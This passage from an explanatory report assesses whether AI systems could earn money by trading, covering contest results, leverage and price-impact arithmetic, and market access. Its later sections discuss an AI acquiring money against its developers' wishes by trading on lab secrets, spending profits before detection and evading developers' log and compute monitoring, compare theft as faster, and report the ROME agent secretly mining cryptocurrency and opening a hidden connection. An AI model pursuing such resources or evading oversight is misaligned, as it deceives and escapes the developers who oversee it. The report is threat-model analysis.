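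| Prediction Arena on Kalshi, January to March 2026 | 57 days | $10,000 | −16.0% to −30.8%; none made money | Cash: 0% |
| HKU, mainly currencies, from April 2026 | 6 weeks | $100,000 | +9.9% to −15.1% | Cash: 0% |

For comparison with the second row, the S&P 500 lost slightly less than a third in the two weeks that ended with the crash of October 1987. Models did badly in most other contests too. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle counted 11 such contests, and the median model made money in only two.

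The winners may have been lucky. If eight models guess at random, about four will beat the index, as happened in the share contest. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect of luck in 91 runs, in which six small and mid-sized models traded through replays of three past periods of the US stock market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Wang found no statistically significant evidence of skill at picking shares in any run, after allowing for how much the model had invested in the market and in popular styles such as growth shares. The models preferred companies with good news, but did about as well when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them between companies.

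Some researchers report better results. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), agents in live markets often beat buying and holding, and one gained 8.6% trading Tesla. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes a test on past Chinese share prices in which the best model gained 85.3%, against 36.9% for the index, while another lost 24.2%. When results vary this widely, the best one is weak evidence of skill. A trading system's return may also not reflect a language model's decisions. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, built a system around language models, but it ran on fixed rules, without the models' advice, during the period when its simulated account gained 34.5%. An S&P 500 fund gained 14.4% over the same period, which was under six months. At one point the account was 26.8% below its peak, against 6.3% for the fund.

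*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest record of agents trading real money. Users funded 3,505 agents to trade 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. The platform took 2.3% of every trade, so buying and then selling cost about 4.5%, and few human traders would have done well with fees that high either.

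Labs have released much stronger models since most of these contests, but general ability does not seem to carry over to trading automatically. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test of 21 models, found that models with high scores on a popular chatbot leaderboard did not necessarily trade better. Forecasting has improved a lot, though. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes tournaments in which the best AI forecasting programs trailed a team of professionals by 20 points per question in spring 2025 and by 0.26, a statistical tie, in summer 2026. Losses on event contracts in early 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to what a model could do now.

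### Trading on tomorrow's news

A model inside a lab would have information that the models in these contests lacked. The investment firm Elm Wealth tested a similar advantage in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026). It showed models the front page of the Wall Street Journal a day early, with all mentions of market moves removed, and let them bet simulated money on US shares and government bonds. The models started each game with $1 million and played 15 rounds.

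Claude guessed the market's direction correctly 61% of the time and finished with $2.6 million on average. Gemini was right only 42% of the time and lost half its money. All four models bet far too much, with average share positions of 7 to 12 times their capital. A stronger version of Gemini was right 55% of the time and still lost 47%. Elm Wealth explains this with a rule of thumb:

compound growth per trade ≈ average return − ½ × variance

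Gemini's average return was 8.3% a round with a standard deviation of 53.3%, so its compound growth was about 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or −6% a round. It was betting too much, which was easy to correct. When the researchers told the models to read Elm Wealth's book on how much to bet, they bet much less, and Gemini ended with a profit of about 30%. Guessing how investors would react was harder. Even the best model got the direction wrong about a third of the time, despite having the next day's news.

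Competition could also reduce the advantage of a good trading model. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, simulated markets in which neural networks forecast and trade. When advanced models trade on their analysis of public records, the price reflects their conclusions, and a trader with a weaker model can learn from the price without repeating the analysis. As more traders adopted the advanced model, the benefit of upgrading to it fell by 44%.

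Better analysis of public records is less of a threat to a lab's secret, because it can't extract a test result that the records don't contain. Shimao also found that traders with better models relied less on private clues, so prices revealed less of what those traders had discovered for themselves. If real markets behave the same way, good public analysis would become common while secrets stayed hidden longer. That would favour the system inside the lab, provided outside models can't work out its secret.

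### A $100,000 account

Suppose a system has $100,000 and makes 50 trades. Each trade has a 60% chance of gaining 5% and a 40% chance of losing 5%, after costs, so the average gain is 1%. The system can borrow to enlarge its positions and always keeps them at the same multiple of its current capital.

| Position, as a multiple of capital | Gain or loss per trade | Typical final balance | Chance of ending below $50,000 |
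|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $155,000 | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | $212,000 | 2% |
| 4 | 20% | $274,000 | 10% |
| 8 | 40% | $88,000 | 44% |
| 10 | 50% | $18,000 | 55% |

Borrowing helps up to a multiple of four and then hurts, although the advantage on each trade stays the same. At a multiple of ten, a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $150 and then $75. The average final balance in the last row is still $11.7 million, because a very small number of accounts would win almost every trade. A system that maximized only its average wealth would therefore choose that multiple, even though it would usually be ruined.

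Prices can also jump. If one trade in a hundred lost 15% overnight instead of 5%, the chance of at least one such loss in 50 trades would be about 40%. A 15% loss would take 60% of an account with fourfold leverage. With eightfold or tenfold leverage, it would wipe out the account and leave a debt.

Running many copies of the system would not spread this risk if they all traded on the same secret, because they would gain or lose together. Agents that share a model can also act alike. Barton and colleagues found that 1,544 of their 3,454 active agents, all using the same underlying model, bought the same cryptocurrency within an hour.

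The example overstates how often a useful secret comes along. Its average gain of 1% is close to what Borri and colleagues' figures imply for knowing the date of a major release, but OpenAI made only nine such releases in almost two years. At that rate, 50 trades would take about ten years. A system would also need other secrets, such as chip orders or the launch plans of smaller products.

### How price impact limits size

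Large orders move prices. Wang's simulation includes a common rule for how much:

price impact = daily volatility × √(order ÷ average daily trading)

Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily trading volume of $500 million, and a secret would earn a trader 1% before the cost of trading. The trader pays that cost once to open the position and again to close it.

| Position | Cost of opening and closing | Expected gain after this cost |
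|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.06% | $940 |
| $5 million | 0.40% | $30,000 |
| $13.9 million | 0.67% | $46,000 |
| $31 million | 1.00% | $0 |

The most anyone can expect to make from this secret is about $46,000, however much money they have. An account that starts at $100,000 and uses leverage of up to four times would typically need at least three and a half years, at 50 trades a year, to grow large enough to take the position with that expected profit.

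Under this rule, doubling the trader's advantage makes the best position four times as large and the expected profit eight times as large. With an advantage of 6%, roughly what Gong measured for technology vendors around Anthropic's COBOL announcement, the best position is $500 million and the expected profit is $10 million. The rule is unreliable for an order as large as a full day's trading, but it suggests that one surprising announcement could be worth more than 200 ordinary ones to a trader who recognised it beforehand.

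The profit also grows in proportion to the share's daily trading volume. If $30 billion of a giant chipmaker's shares trade every day, the $46,000 profit becomes $2.8 million. But a secret about one model is much less likely to move the share price of a company that size by 1%.

Software can beat the market. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, the most successful computer-driven fund, earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. But its methods would not work as well with more money, so Renaissance has kept the fund at roughly $10 billion and paid out the profits.

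### Shares and event contracts

An event contract suits a small account better than shares do. The bettor on OpenAI's browser made $7,000 from a $40,000 stake. The same stake in shares, with an advantage of 1%, would have made about $400 on average. The contract also needs no borrowing, and the bettor can't lose more than the stake.

But a trader can buy much less in launch contracts than in shares. The 13 new accounts that bet on the browser staked a total of $309,486. If they paid 85 cents per contract on average, they made about $55,000. That is close to the $46,000 maximum in the share example, with a fraction of the money at risk. Shares can gain more when the secret is bigger, whereas a launch contract pays one dollar whether the new product is a minor update or puts an entire industry out of business.

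Small markets also have high trading costs. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that buys at 50 cents may only get 48 when it sells. Exchanges frequently rejected the models' live orders because nobody would take the other side of the trade. An insider who holds a contract until it pays out avoids the cost of selling, but still needs someone to bet against the launch.

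### Access and control of the money

AI agents that have a human sponsor can now access markets without much difficulty. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let more than a million customers connect their accounts to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The customer has to approve every trade, and the assistant cannot make payments or withdraw money (Hong 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*).

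Controlling the proceeds is much harder, because a bank or brokerage account belongs to a human or company that can close it. Prediction Arena gave each model an isolated account, with no way to borrow or move money elsewhere. Gong expects supervised agents with limited powers to remain the most plausible arrangement in the near future.

An AI system can use its trading profits only if it spends them before somebody detects the trades and freezes the money, as the SEC did within days in the Heinz case. The system also has to avoid notice by its own developers, who can read its logs and count the computers it uses. It could attract less attention by making small trades, but it would earn less.

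### Which outcomes have occurred

AI agents already commonly trade for their users. Barton and colleagues' 3,505 agents traded with real money, and the gains and losses belonged to the people who had funded the agents. The main risks are that users lose money, and that an agent trades on a secret it found in its user's files.

A lab could also fund itself by trading on its own unreleased models. US law would probably allow this, but there is no documented case of it. The closest example is High-Flyer, the fund that paid for DeepSeek's work. *ChatGPT Can't Pick the Stocks* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes this kind of fund, which trains a model on past prices, from someone who asks a chatbot which shares will rise. A lab could do either, but selling access to its models pays better. Anthropic took in $17 billion that way in the third quarter of 2026, as much as it would earn from 1,700 of the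 $10 million trades in the example.

The third possibility is that a system acquires money against its developers' wishes. The closest documented case did not involve trading. Researchers at Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The researchers noticed and tightened their controls. ROME is not known to have made a profit, and its behaviour may have been a side effect of training rather than a plan to make money.

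Some agents have held money with their developers' consent. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. The bot then promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and admirers sent the bot coins that were soon worth more than $1 million. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet. The money came from donations and publicity rather than skill at trading.

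### Paid work and theft as alternatives

Trading looks like a poor way for an AI system to make money. It needs capital, which it can lose, and any profit above the market's return comes from other traders who are trying to avoid paying it. Paid work needs little capital, and both sides can gain. In CEO-Bench, a Princeton test described in 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), models ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Most ended with less than that, but Claude Fable 5 reached $47 million in its best run. Simulated customers are easier to win than real ones, however. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) mentions a real agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, enough to rent eight chips for ten hours.

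Theft can be much faster than trading. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in a single attack. Making that much would take more than 32,000 trades that each earned $46,000. A system that is good at finding software flaws might therefore gain more by stealing, and it would not have to predict how investors will react to news about AI.

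On the other hand, people who sell shares to an insider usually never find out, while the victim of a theft knows the money is gone and starts looking for it, as Bybit did within hours. Paid work leaves a record of customers and invoices, and an agent already working for a lab may have little chance to take a second job. Trading on a secret takes only a few orders, and the agent may have learned the secret while doing its assigned work. Such secrets should also become more valuable as models improve. If one secret affected thousands of companies at once, the limit on how much an agent could make from any single share would matter much less.

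Public contests may also make AI systems look worse at trading than they are. ThinkAdvisor quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, who expects that when these strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Traders with a profitable method have reason to keep it quiet, and so would an AI system trading for itself. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence against such trading than it would be against theft.
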